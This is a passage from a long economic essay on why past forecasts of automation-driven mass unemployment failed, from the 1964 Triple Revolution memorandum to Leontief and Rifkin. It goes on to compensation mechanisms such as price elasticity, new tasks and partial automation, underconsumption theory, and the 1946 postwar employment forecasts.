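Their most striking figure was that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". They wrote that if cybernation spread through services, there would be no significant private job creation in the coming years. Ben Seligman, one of the signatories, gave a breakdown in Commentary for almost the same period that shows why the number was so small. Governments had hired 46% of the new workers directly. Government purchases accounted for another 19%, non-profit institutions for 16%, and part-time jobs in private firms for 14%. The remaining 5% were full-time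 jobs in private firms that did not depend on government. The period also began near the top of a boom and included two recessions, so it was a poor guide to the years ahead.

The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, partly because jobless people could not buy what the machines produced. It also proposed public works, housing and more teachers, but warned that even these measures were unlikely to bring full employment.

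Seligman went further and made a prediction that could be tested almost immediately. Congress had just cut taxes to encourage spending, and he wrote that using the tax cut against hard-core unemployment was like "trying to light a match to Antarctica". He doubted that even the expected $30 billion of extra demand would do much for displaced miners, packinghouse workers and car workers, whose skills were no longer in demand.

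### The commission's answer

President Johnson signed a law in August 1964 that set up a commission to study automation. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson. In their February 1966 report, they dissented from the view that the country was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete.

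The National Commission based its answer on a simple piece of arithmetic. When workers produce more per hour, firms need fewer hours of work for the same output, and when the labour force grows, more people need jobs. Unemployment therefore stays steady only if

output growth = productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours worked

The commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year across the whole economy (the private sector's trend was 3.2%) and the labour force by 1.9%, for a total of 4.7%. Hours per worker were falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year, which lowers the required output growth to about 4.3%. The commission put it at "in excess of 4 percent".

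The Triple Revolution committee had similarly calculated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year, about 5% of output at the time, to keep unemployment from rising. So the two groups largely agreed about how much growth the country needed, but disagreed about whether it was achievable. Seligman's estimate was higher. With 60 million private workers, he reckoned, the country needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to offset productivity growth of 3.6%, and another 1.5 million for young people entering the workforce. That implies output growth of about 6% a year. He had treated three years of recovery from a recession as normal.

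The commission read the productivity figures more carefully. Annual productivity growth had risen from 2% before the end of the Second World War to 3.2% afterwards, but outside farming it had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. Much of the increase had therefore come from farming, where computers played little part.

It also showed that a small shortfall in growth could produce the unemployment that had caused so much alarm. Output grew by 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Most of that fall came after the tax cut of early 1964, when the rate was still 5.4%.

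The tax cut also tested Seligman's claim about the hard core. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made the least educated unemployable, extra spending should have helped them least. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with employers hiring from the front. People with little schooling stood near the back, as did many Black workers because of discrimination, and employers reached them only when demand was strong.

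The Vietnam War complicates this result because it added military spending and took young men out of the labour market. Unemployment eventually dropped to 3.4%. But the rate had already fallen to 4.4% by July 1965, when Johnson announced a large increase in troops, so the war can't explain all of the improvement, though it may explain much of the later drop. The memorandum had argued that military and space spending was holding unemployment down, and the war years support that point. They are still evidence against its main claim, because once orders came in, firms hired workers they supposedly had no further use for.

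Private employers added nearly 10 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Productivity growth, which the committee had expected to accelerate, has generally been 2% a year or less since the 1960s. The memorandum was a false alarm on any reasonable reading of "coming years". It was not a self-defeating forecast either, because Congress had passed the tax cut before the committee wrote to Johnson, and the government never adopted the guaranteed income that the signatories thought essential.

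The commission took the problem seriously. It noted that the American economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5% a year for long, so even its lower growth requirement would be hard to meet. It recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people whom private employers would not hire. The memorandum's signatories could have welcomed both proposals. Reuther and other members still complained that the report lacked urgency.

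### The commission's own forecast for 1975

At the commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected what work Americans would be doing in 1975. The commission told the bureau to assume that neither the public nor the government would tolerate another period of slow growth, and the bureau assumed 3% unemployment. On that basis, it projected that 88.7 million people would be employed, 26% more than in 1964.

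Actual employment was about 86 million, on a slightly narrower count that left out the youngest teenagers. Measured consistently, employment grew by about 24%. The forecast was good for one made eleven years ahead, and growth on that scale was far from the end of private job creation.

The projections by occupation also hold up fairly well. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) gives actual figures for 1972 and 1982. The last column below shows estimates for 1975, in millions of workers, interpolated linearly between those years.

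| Occupation | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Estimate for 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 8.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Managers and officials | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Clerical | 10.7 | 14.6 | 15.6 |
| Sales | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Craft workers and foremen | 9.0 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Operatives (mostly semi-skilled factory workers) | 12.9 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| Labourers outside farming | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
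| Service workers | 9.3 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

These estimates are rough because official job categories changed somewhat after 1964 and a straight line misses the recession of 1974–75, which hit factories hard. The bureau made its largest error on operatives. It expected nearly 2 million more of them, but by 1982 there were slightly fewer than in 1964. The number of clerical workers grew faster than the bureau projected, despite the spread of computers.

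Unemployment averaged 8.5% in 1975, nearly three times the assumed 3%. The commission had protected itself by writing that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy rather than technology. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in December 1966 that if unemployment is defined as the result of bad fiscal policy, then good fiscal policy is the remedy by definition, and no unemployment figure can count against that explanation.

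The same reviewer asked what would happen if wages and prices rose whenever the government tried to raise employment, a question the commission had not dealt with. The government's informal limit on wage increases, 3.2% a year, was already failing. Inflation became the central problem of the 1970s, when it made governments reluctant to increase spending to reduce unemployment. The commission was right that automation had not caused the joblessness of the early 1960s, but it was far too confident that governments could prevent unemployment from rising again.

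### Leontief and Rifkin

By September 1982 American unemployment was above 10%. That month Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Scientific American* that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced muscle while computers were taking over mental work, in services as well as factories. He also noted, as worried Americans had twenty years earlier, that unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next.

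Leontief feared joblessness partly because working hours were no longer falling as Keynes had expected. Keynes thought shorter hours would spread the benefits of technology. The manufacturing week did shrink from 67 hours in 1870 to under 42 by the mid-1940s, which shared out the remaining work, but the decline then slowed.

In 1983 Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. He predicted "massive problems of unemployment and dislocation" over the next 30 to 40 years, as quoted by ITIF. That period ended between 2013 and 2023 without the massive unemployment he predicted. The 2008 financial crisis was still affecting the economy in 2013, but ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), which disputes a later estimate by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, reports that the United States then added 16 million jobs and that unemployment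 stood at 3.7%.

Leontief was more accurate about who would gain. His example was an Iowa farm family who worked far fewer hours than their parents had and lived better, because they owned the machines. The blog Conversable Economist objects that most of their neighbours had left farming, so the change was not painless. It still credits Leontief with foreseeing wider income inequality and poorer prospects for low-skilled workers.

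When Leontief turned to detailed modelling, the results were less alarming. He and the economist Faye Duchin used a table of what each industry buys from the others and how much labour of each kind it needs, then worked out how computers would change those needs. According to a description of their 1986 book, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the transition went smoothly.

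*Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987) identified a gap in even that milder forecast. Automation lowers costs, which can lower prices, and lower prices can lead people to buy more. The model left out this effect because it took consumer demand as an input instead of calculating it. Hunt and Hunt made the same criticism, using banking and insurance as an example. Between 1972 and 1982, clerks became a smaller share of finance firms' staff, a change that by itself would have cut clerical jobs there by 6.9%. But the industry grew so much that it employed 37% more clerks.

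The activist and writer Jeremy Rifkin made the broadest claim, announcing a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs" in *The End of Work* (Rifkin, 1995). In a 1995 newspaper interview in Elon University's archive of predictions, he accepted that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed since the Industrial Revolution, but said it would not do so this time. Farm workers had once moved into factories and factory workers into offices, but now computers were entering every sector at once, and he could see nowhere for displaced workers to go.

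In the Mother Jones article *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, Jeremy Rifkin wrote that automation might displace as many as 90 million of America's 124 million jobs. He was describing exposure, meaning what machines could technically do, and he gave no deadline. By 2023 about 161 million Americans had jobs. Rifkin also listed occupations he thought were heading for "virtual extinction". Of these, telephone operators have nearly disappeared, but the country still has millions of salesclerks and about a million receptionists.

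One forecast in Rifkin's book did have a date. *Capitalism without work?*, a review in Green Left, reports that he cited a study by a metalworkers' federation, which predicted that within 30 years as little as 2% of the existing world workforce would be enough to produce all the goods people needed. The 30 years ended around 2025, when farming alone still employed about a quarter of the world's workers. It is hard to see why firms and farms would have kept paying so many people if they could have met demand with so few, so the forecast seems wrong even if it was only about how many workers would be needed, not how many would have jobs.

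The free-market group FEE answered Rifkin in the 1990s with figures showing that the United States had lost 14 million jobs since 1991 and created 15.5 million. Someone who looked only at closures and layoffs would have seen evidence for the end of work and missed the net gain of 1.5 million jobs.

### What the forecasters held fixed

Most of these forecasters described the machines of their time fairly accurately. They went wrong by tracing the effects of one change through the economy while assuming something else would stay the same.

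| Forecast | Accurate observation | What the forecaster held fixed | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo, 1821 | A machine can pay its owner while reducing the money for wages | How owners pay for machines | None | Could not fail |
| Keynes on hours, 1930 | Output per person would multiply | What people want to buy | 2030 | Unexpired, and very unlikely to come true |
| Triple Revolution, 1964 | Output per hour was rising unusually fast | Slow growth in demand | "Coming years" | False alarm |
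| Commission, 1966 | More spending had reduced unemployment | Government's ability to keep demand growing | 1975 | Right on jobs, wrong on unemployment |
| Leontief, 1983 | Computers were taking over mental work | The range of goods and services | 2013–2023 | False alarm on unemployment |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Computers were entering every sector | The kinds of work available | None for most claims | Jobs have grown, not declined |

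Only Ricardo described his assumption as a simplification and explained what would happen without it. The commission also stated its assumption, but treated it as something the government could guarantee. Its error shows that optimists can also wrongly assume that something will stay constant.

Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that forecasters who count only the jobs lost miss how machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In their LSE article, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth stress that forecasters also look at new ways of making existing products and overlook products that nobody has invented yet. This mistake is understandable, since forecasters in 1995 could observe what bank tellers did but had no app developers to observe.

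The forecasters knew the history. A former US labour secretary, in a passage the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted in its journal in 1965, acknowledged that new industries had always absorbed displaced workers in the long run, but said that machinery was now developing faster than new industries were. Leontief and Rifkin also knew the precedents and gave reasons for expecting a break with them. Pointing out that earlier fears came to nothing therefore does little to rebut such forecasts. A critic has to show that the particular reasons behind them are mistaken, as the commission did with its figures on growth and schooling.

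A forecaster who knows that something else will change still doesn't know how soon. US unemployment fell to about 4% within two years after 1964. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, labourers' wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with rising productivity, by many of the estimates that Mokyr and his colleagues cite.

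## Why automation did not leave most people without work

When machines take over people's tasks, they also set off changes that create work, either in the same industry or in very different ones. Economists call these changes compensation mechanisms. Each depends on a condition that has mostly held for two centuries, and most of the failed forecasts of joblessness left out at least one of the mechanisms.

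### Lower prices

When competition makes firms pass on the savings from new machines as lower prices, customers buy more. Whether the industry ends up with more workers or fewer depends on how much more they buy. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent.

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the arithmetic for a single industry. If each worker produces A units and customers buy D(p) units at price p, the industry needs this many workers:

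L = D(p) / A

In a competitive market the price equals the wage divided by A, so when productivity doubles, the price halves. If the elasticity stays constant, purchases grow in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives the change in employment:

L is proportional to A^(e−1)

With e = 1.5, doubling productivity multiplies employment by 2^0.5, a rise of about 41%. With e = 0.5, it multiplies employment by 2^−0.5, a fall of about 29%. With e = 1, employment stays the same because the extra sales offset the saved labour.

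Bessen tested this on American cotton textiles, steel and cars. In all three, employment and productivity rose together for decades before employment fell. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labour. Some of the growth in consumption came from a larger and richer population, so Bessen estimated demand per person and found that its elasticity had fallen sharply in each industry. The last two columns below apply the formula to his estimates.

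| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Effect of 10% higher productivity on jobs, early | Same effect, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +11% | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +27% | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +73% | −8% |

Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some much more than others. When cloth was expensive, a family bought only the clothes it needed most. As the price fell, it bought more clothes, and eventually curtains. Once most households had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales very little, and each gain in productivity reduced employment. American mills making broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes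 most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

He describes the elasticities as very rough, and they were estimated in hindsight. Anyone using the formula to make a forecast in 1910 would have had to guess how many Americans would want a car at a fraction of that year's price, when hardly anyone owned one. So the theory explains why employment can rise or fall, but it is much less useful for predicting when employment in a particular industry will change direction.

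The mechanism also depends on prices falling. Quartz (2026) gives supermarket self-checkout as a case where they don't. The kiosks move work from cashiers to customers without much gain in productivity, so groceries get no cheaper and shoppers have no reason to buy more.

An industry with inelastic demand can shed workers without raising overall unemployment. In the example with e = 0.5, customers buy 41% more at half the price, so they spend 29% less on the product and can spend the difference on something else. Farming is the largest historical case. It employed roughly 40% of American workers in the early 1900s and employs about 1% now. People can eat only so much, so as food got cheaper they spent more of their income on other things. Such a shift avoids raising unemployment as long as total spending doesn't fall and the other things still take people to produce.

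### New kinds of work

Many of those other things did not exist when the farm jobs disappeared. In a 2019 article, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treated production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which displaces workers. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that automation always reduces the labour share (the part of income paid to workers) and may reduce the demand for labour even while productivity rises. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

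Suppose that making a product takes ten equally costly tasks and people do six of them, so the labour share is 60%. If machines take over one of the six, the share falls to 50%, and output has to grow by 20% for total wages to return to their original level. If a new task for people then replaces one of the machines' tasks, the share returns to 60%, and total wages end up higher than they were originally by the same percentage as output.

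Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, includes two other forces that help workers. Firms invest more as automation makes production cheaper, and they improve the machines they already have. These improvements lower costs but displace hardly anyone, because people had already stopped doing those tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that the two forces don't fully make up for displacement. Even when the forces are strong, wages rise by less than output per worker. The creation of new tasks does more to counteract displacement.

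Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures suggest that new tasks offset the work displaced by automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but offset less of it afterwards. According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, total wages per head grew by 2.5% a year in the first period and by only 1.33% a year from 1987 to 2017, with almost no growth after 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. However, they inferred the new tasks from industry statistics rather than observing them directly.

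The US Census Bureau keeps a more direct record of new kinds of work. Americans describe their jobs to the bureau in their own words, and its staff look up the answers in an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. They add a title when enough people report a job that the index doesn't cover. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index and excluded titles that only reworded existing ones. "Software applications developer", for example, did not count as new because "software developer" was already there. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job added to the index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in factory production jobs.

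The Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each job title, so the researchers estimated it. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers were in new jobs, and they called the result approximate.

*BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Bank of America's argument that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. People who cite this figure rarely mention that it relies on an index of job titles, which can add a title long after the work began. The index added "sommelier" only in 2010, though people were certainly serving wine before then. Most new titles are specialities within older lines of work, such as fingernail technician or solar electrician. They are evidence that work keeps dividing into new kinds, which is a weaker claim than that most of today's jobs are new.

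*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, checks their earlier method by matching workers' own descriptions of their jobs to the index. It finds that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had job titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high as well, though perhaps by less, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers. The direct count may be somewhat low, since the researchers treated doubtful matches as old work, but it still amounts to more than 25 million people.

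Automation itself does not seem to create these jobs. The 2024 study compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. Some patents resembled the tasks that workers performed, such as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing, while others resembled what an occupation produced, such as a 1999 patent for a method of repairing fingernails. New job titles appeared where patents resembling an occupation's output were common. Patents resembling workers' tasks did not predict new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected.

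To check that inventions were causing these changes, Autor and colleagues traced the patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the result held. So the replacement jobs come from inventions other than those that automate work, and from changes in demand, such as an ageing population's need for more care. The two kinds of invention have tended to arrive together, but nothing guarantees that they will. The study suggests that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while inventions that create work have had no stronger effect than before. The researchers warned that their measures are too imprecise to settle this.

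People must also be able to do the new work better or more cheaply than machines. This has given those who can do it some bargaining power, at least for a time. Workers in new job titles earn about 2% more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is almost 5% for titles added since 2000 and has vanished for those added in the 1970s, as one would expect if a skill loses its scarcity value once enough people learn it. More educated and younger workers get a disproportionate share of these jobs, so the jobs often don't go to the people whom machines displaced.

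### Automating only part of a job

Machines usually take over some of a job's tasks and leave the rest. Bessen traced the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 census to 2010. Several had disappeared, but he could attribute only the disappearance of lift operators mainly to automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared for lack of customers, and telegraph operators because their customers switched to other technologies.

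Bessen's count of occupations eliminated by automation can miss large job losses, because an occupation can survive with very few people in it. When American cities switched to mechanical telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50–80% within a decade. The count does not include telephone operators among the eliminated occupations.

Partial automation can help the workers who remain. In many jobs, the quality of the whole depends on every part, so a good legal strategy is of little use if nobody has read the documents properly. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It models such a job by multiplying the qualities of its tasks together. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

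In a simple version, a lawyer divides ten hours between reviewing documents and planning strategy. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the two qualities multiplied together. Five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If software reviews the documents at quality 5, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on strategy, and the result is 5 × 10 = 50. Even software that reviews at quality 3, worse than the lawyer did, raises the total to 30, and software at quality 8 raises it to 80. As long as the software only reviews documents, improving it makes the lawyer's hours more valuable. But if the software can also plan strategy, the client may not need the lawyer.

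The example shows why a lawyer might earn more, but not how many lawyers will have work. In May 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the job might simply shrink and need fewer people. If each lawyer can serve ten times as many clients, the profession keeps its size only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If the software costs almost nothing and the price of legal work falls to a tenth of its old level, Bessen's formula gives about three times as many lawyers when the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and about a third as many when it is 0.5. Better service might bring in some extra clients, but the number of jobs still depends heavily on demand.

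Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers in total. In an essay that Lichtenberg quotes, the writer David Oks points out that teller numbers have since fallen steeply as customers moved to banking on their phones. Phones removed most people's reason to visit a branch, even though they did the tellers' remaining tasks no better than the tellers did.

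Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that the outcome depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left mostly with unusual cases and dealing with clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If the machine does the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall.

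The remaining tasks protect workers less when machines can carry out several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that weigh the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating work between people and AI. Such a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because handing the work to a person and back would cost more than the AI's mistakes. But automating the last and hardest tasks is often expensive. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied computer vision and found that automation would save an individual firm money on only about 11% of the labour (measured by pay) that the technology could affect. They expect partial automation to be the sensible long-run choice in many cases. Their estimate rises sharply if one supplier can spread the cost of a system across the whole economy.

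### Falling wages

If prices, new products and leftover tasks do not create enough work, wages can fall until employers want to hire people again. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how this slows automation in an earlier model by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, so automating the next task saves less money.

If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for £12, an employer paying £20 an hour saves £8 by using it. If the wage falls to £11, the worker is cheaper. But if the machine's cost later drops to £4, the wage has to fall below £4 for the worker to stay cheaper. In theory, a person can always compete at a low enough wage, but that is little comfort to someone worried about income. The wage may be less than the person can live on, and many people would stop looking for work long before wages fell that far.

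### The lump of labour fallacy

The amount of work to be done is not fixed. When cloth became cheaper after 1800, for example, Americans wanted far more of it, so there was more to weave. Economists often answer fears about machines by accusing people of the lump of labour fallacy, a phrase the British economist David Schloss introduced in 1891 for the belief that the amount of work is fixed. If that belief were true, every task a machine took over would permanently reduce the work left for people.

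Schloss gave no detailed argument for his dismissal. Autor and colleagues (2026) give the modern economic argument for it: higher productivity makes people richer, and people always want more goods and services, so there will always be more work. They caution that this argument is "not as ironclad as it may appear". Demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share stays constant. That share was roughly constant for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States it has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

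The argument is weak where it assumes that because people will want more, people will be needed to make it. Leontief's horses are a counterexample, since farmers with tractors kept ploughing without horses. So someone can expect AI to cause mass joblessness without believing that the amount of work is fixed. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, accept that the economy has created more jobs than it has lost over the past two hundred years. They describe the central worry about AI as being that machines might do the new work too, and showing that there will be new work does not answer that worry.

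What the work will pay is also unsettled, and economic models give quite different answers. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI always raises output per worker but lowers wages only if it can replace labour much more easily than existing estimates suggest. That is reassuring if the estimates apply to AI, but we can't learn much from past data about a machine with abilities no earlier machine had.

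*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model with a gloomier result. Data raises wages by making machines more productive, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. If the tasks depend strongly on one another, the two effects eventually cancel out, and wages stagnate even if output grows explosively. If firms can easily substitute one task for another, some tasks are never automated and wages keep rising.

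### When all the mechanisms fail together

Each mechanism can fail on its own. Lower prices do little to raise employment in an industry whose customers already have enough, and new work may arrive too slowly. All the mechanisms would fail under full substitution, when machines can do every task people are paid for, including newly created ones. Machines would produce any extra output customers bought and do any new tasks that new products created, and no job would have a remaining part for people to concentrate on. Bessen similarly argues that once machines completely replace the people in a single occupation, higher demand for its output no longer creates jobs there.

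To leave most people without work, machines would have to be able to do people's jobs and also cost less than any wage people would accept. If they cost more, falling wages would keep some people in work. There would also have to be enough machines. If computing power were scarce, its owners would use it where it earned most and leave other tasks to people, even tasks that machines could do better.

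*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a formal version of this last condition for physical work that the economy cannot do without. Some people will keep doing such a task if replacing all the labour it requires would take more computing power than will ever be available. The result holds only if computing power has a fixed ceiling, and it guarantees work only for as many people as those tasks require, which might be a small part of the population.

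Full substitution could also take a long time. Farboodi and her colleagues find that even when machines eventually take over every task in their model, each halving of the share left to people takes longer than the one before.

However, most people could lose their work even if machines could not do every paid task. This would happen if demand were inelastic in the industries that machines transform, new work went mainly to a small group of experts, and wages elsewhere fell so low that many people gave up looking. There would then be too few tasks that only people could do to employ everyone at a wage they would accept.

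## The claim that automation destroys its own customers

A firm gains when it cuts its own wage bill, but it sells its goods to people who live on wages from other firms. If all firms replace workers with machines, they may run out of customers. This is a version of underconsumption theory, the view that capitalist economies tend to produce more than people have the income to buy. It predicts a fall in aggregate demand, which is total spending on goods and services:

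1. Wages pay for most consumption.
2. Machines take over work, so firms pay less in wages.
3. The owners who gain the difference do not spend it.
4. So firms cannot sell their output, and the economy contracts.

The first premise is broadly true in rich countries. The second holds if the compensation mechanisms fail or work too slowly. Even if both are true, the conclusion also requires the third.

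### What has to replace 100 of wages

Suppose a firm pays its workers 100 a month, of which they spend 90. It replaces them with machines that cost almost nothing to run, so the 100 of wages becomes 100 of profit. Total demand stays the same only if the change leads somebody else to spend 90 more.

| Case | Owners consume | Owners invest | Others spend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
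| Owners leave 40 idle | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Owners invest more | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Government borrows 33 of the idle profit and gives it to the workers | 40 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Competition forces the firm to cut prices by the full 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Investment counts because the owners have to pay somebody to build the new factory. In the last row, the firm makes no extra profit, and its customers have 100 more to spend on other things. The table assumes that they spend as large a share of it as the workers did.

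In the second row, demand falls by 30. Shopkeepers lose that income and cut their own spending, so demand falls further. If everyone who loses income cuts spending by half of the loss, the total fall is 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, which adds up to 60. If they cut by nine-tenths of the loss, the total is 300. A small shortfall can therefore cause a deep slump, but demand eventually stops falling.

### From Sismondi to the right to consume

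After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's exporters shipped more goods than their markets could absorb. Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital* recounts that by 1818, shops at the Cape of Good Hope were full of European goods that nobody would buy, even below European prices. It also quotes Sismondi, who looked at England and saw "production increasing, whilst enjoyments were diminishing". He blamed how income was distributed, not the machines. In an extract reprinted in *Functional socialism*, he imagined a self-employed worker whose machine does twelve hours' work in two. That worker can take the rest of the day off, but a wage earner in the same position may lose their job.

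The English economist Thomas Malthus also thought that a general glut was possible, but he worried that the rich would save too much. He valued landlords partly because they bought so much and produced so little. Say replied that people sell things in order to buy other things, so production creates the income that buys what is produced. He thought a surplus of cloth meant a shortage of some other good. Ricardo's followers agreed with Say.

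Say would have expected the owners in the example to consume or invest all of their 100, since idle money earns nothing. Over decades, owners have roughly done so. But a frightened owner may hold cash for a year or two, and in a slump most owners are frightened at once. Gluts therefore do happen, as Sismondi argued, although Say was right that they are temporary.

Luxemburg revived the argument in 1913 by asking who buys the goods that yield the profits owners plan to reinvest. Workers can spend only their wages, and owners don't consume the profits they reinvest. She concluded that the buyers had to be outside capitalism, among peasants, artisans and colonies, and that growth would become impossible once capitalism had absorbed them all. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had already argued that capitalist production "creates its own market" however little people consume, provided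 that industries grow in the right proportions. Luxemburg quotes this view and rejects it.

The Bolshevik Bukharin (1925) gave a simpler answer in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. Expanding firms hire more workers and order more machinery, which adds to demand. This spending is the 50 of investment in the example, and it removes the need for outside buyers. Outsiders would not help much anyway unless they bought more from capitalist firms than they sold to them.

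Luxemburg's question still has some force, because a firm has little reason to build a factory if it does not expect consumers to buy more. Investment can make up for weak consumer demand, but it depends on confidence and can drop quickly. Luxemburg gave no date for the collapse she predicted. Capitalism has since absorbed most of the non-capitalist world she had in mind, and output has multiplied.

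In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution treated the problem as a fault in how society distributes income. It argued that a job was the main mechanism "for granting the right to consume". In its account, people without jobs became "minimum consumers", so firms did not produce the goods those people would have bought, and other workers lost their jobs in turn. This version is better than Luxemburg's because it does not make collapse inevitable. A government could prevent it by finding another way to distribute income.

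### The slump that economists expected in 1946

The end of the Second World War let economists see what happens when a huge source of spending disappears. At the war's peak, government purchases were almost half of American GDP. They fell by 70% within a year, while the armed forces released 13 million people (Fujita, Ramey and Roded, 2024, *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?*). In August 1945 the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion predicted that unemployment could reach 8 million, or more than 13%, by the following spring. The economist W. S. Woytinsky, quoted by Cafe Hayek (2012), recalled other projections of 20 million or more.

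Unemployment peaked at 4.2%. *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick, 1947) explains what went wrong with the official projections, which Everett Hagen had drawn up. The figures below, in millions, compare the projection he thought most probable with the outcome in the first quarter of 1946.

| | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in work | 46.5 | 51.2 |
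| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Total labour force | 62.8 | 58.9 |

The army shrank faster than planned, which should have raised unemployment. But almost 4 million fewer people than expected were working, serving or looking for a job. Hagen had not considered that many veterans might rest before seeking work. Employers also kept more staff than he expected, partly because a wartime tax on high profits left some firms bearing only 14.5% of the cost of extra wages until the end of 1945.

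Private spending also replaced much of what the government had stopped buying. In Hagen and Kirkpatrick's figures, annual government spending fell by $49 billion, after adjusting for prices, between the third quarter of 1945 and the second quarter of 1946. Consumption rose by $13 billion, business investment and house building by $12.5 billion, and net exports by $5 billion. Together these increases offset a little over 60% of the cut. Output fell, but unemployment stayed far below the predicted level.

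The usual explanation is that households spent their wartime savings on things they had gone without. Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* points out that the rise in consumer spending from 1945 to 1946 offset no more than 20% of the fall in government spending. Fujita and colleagues put more weight on investment. The war had left the country short of houses, cars and civilian machinery, and firms and families rushed to buy them once factories returned to civilian production.

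Prices rose by 20% in the year and a half after the war. The economist Lawrence Klein wrote in 1946 that forecasters who had warned of deflation should have recommended the opposite policies (quoted in Econlib, 2012).

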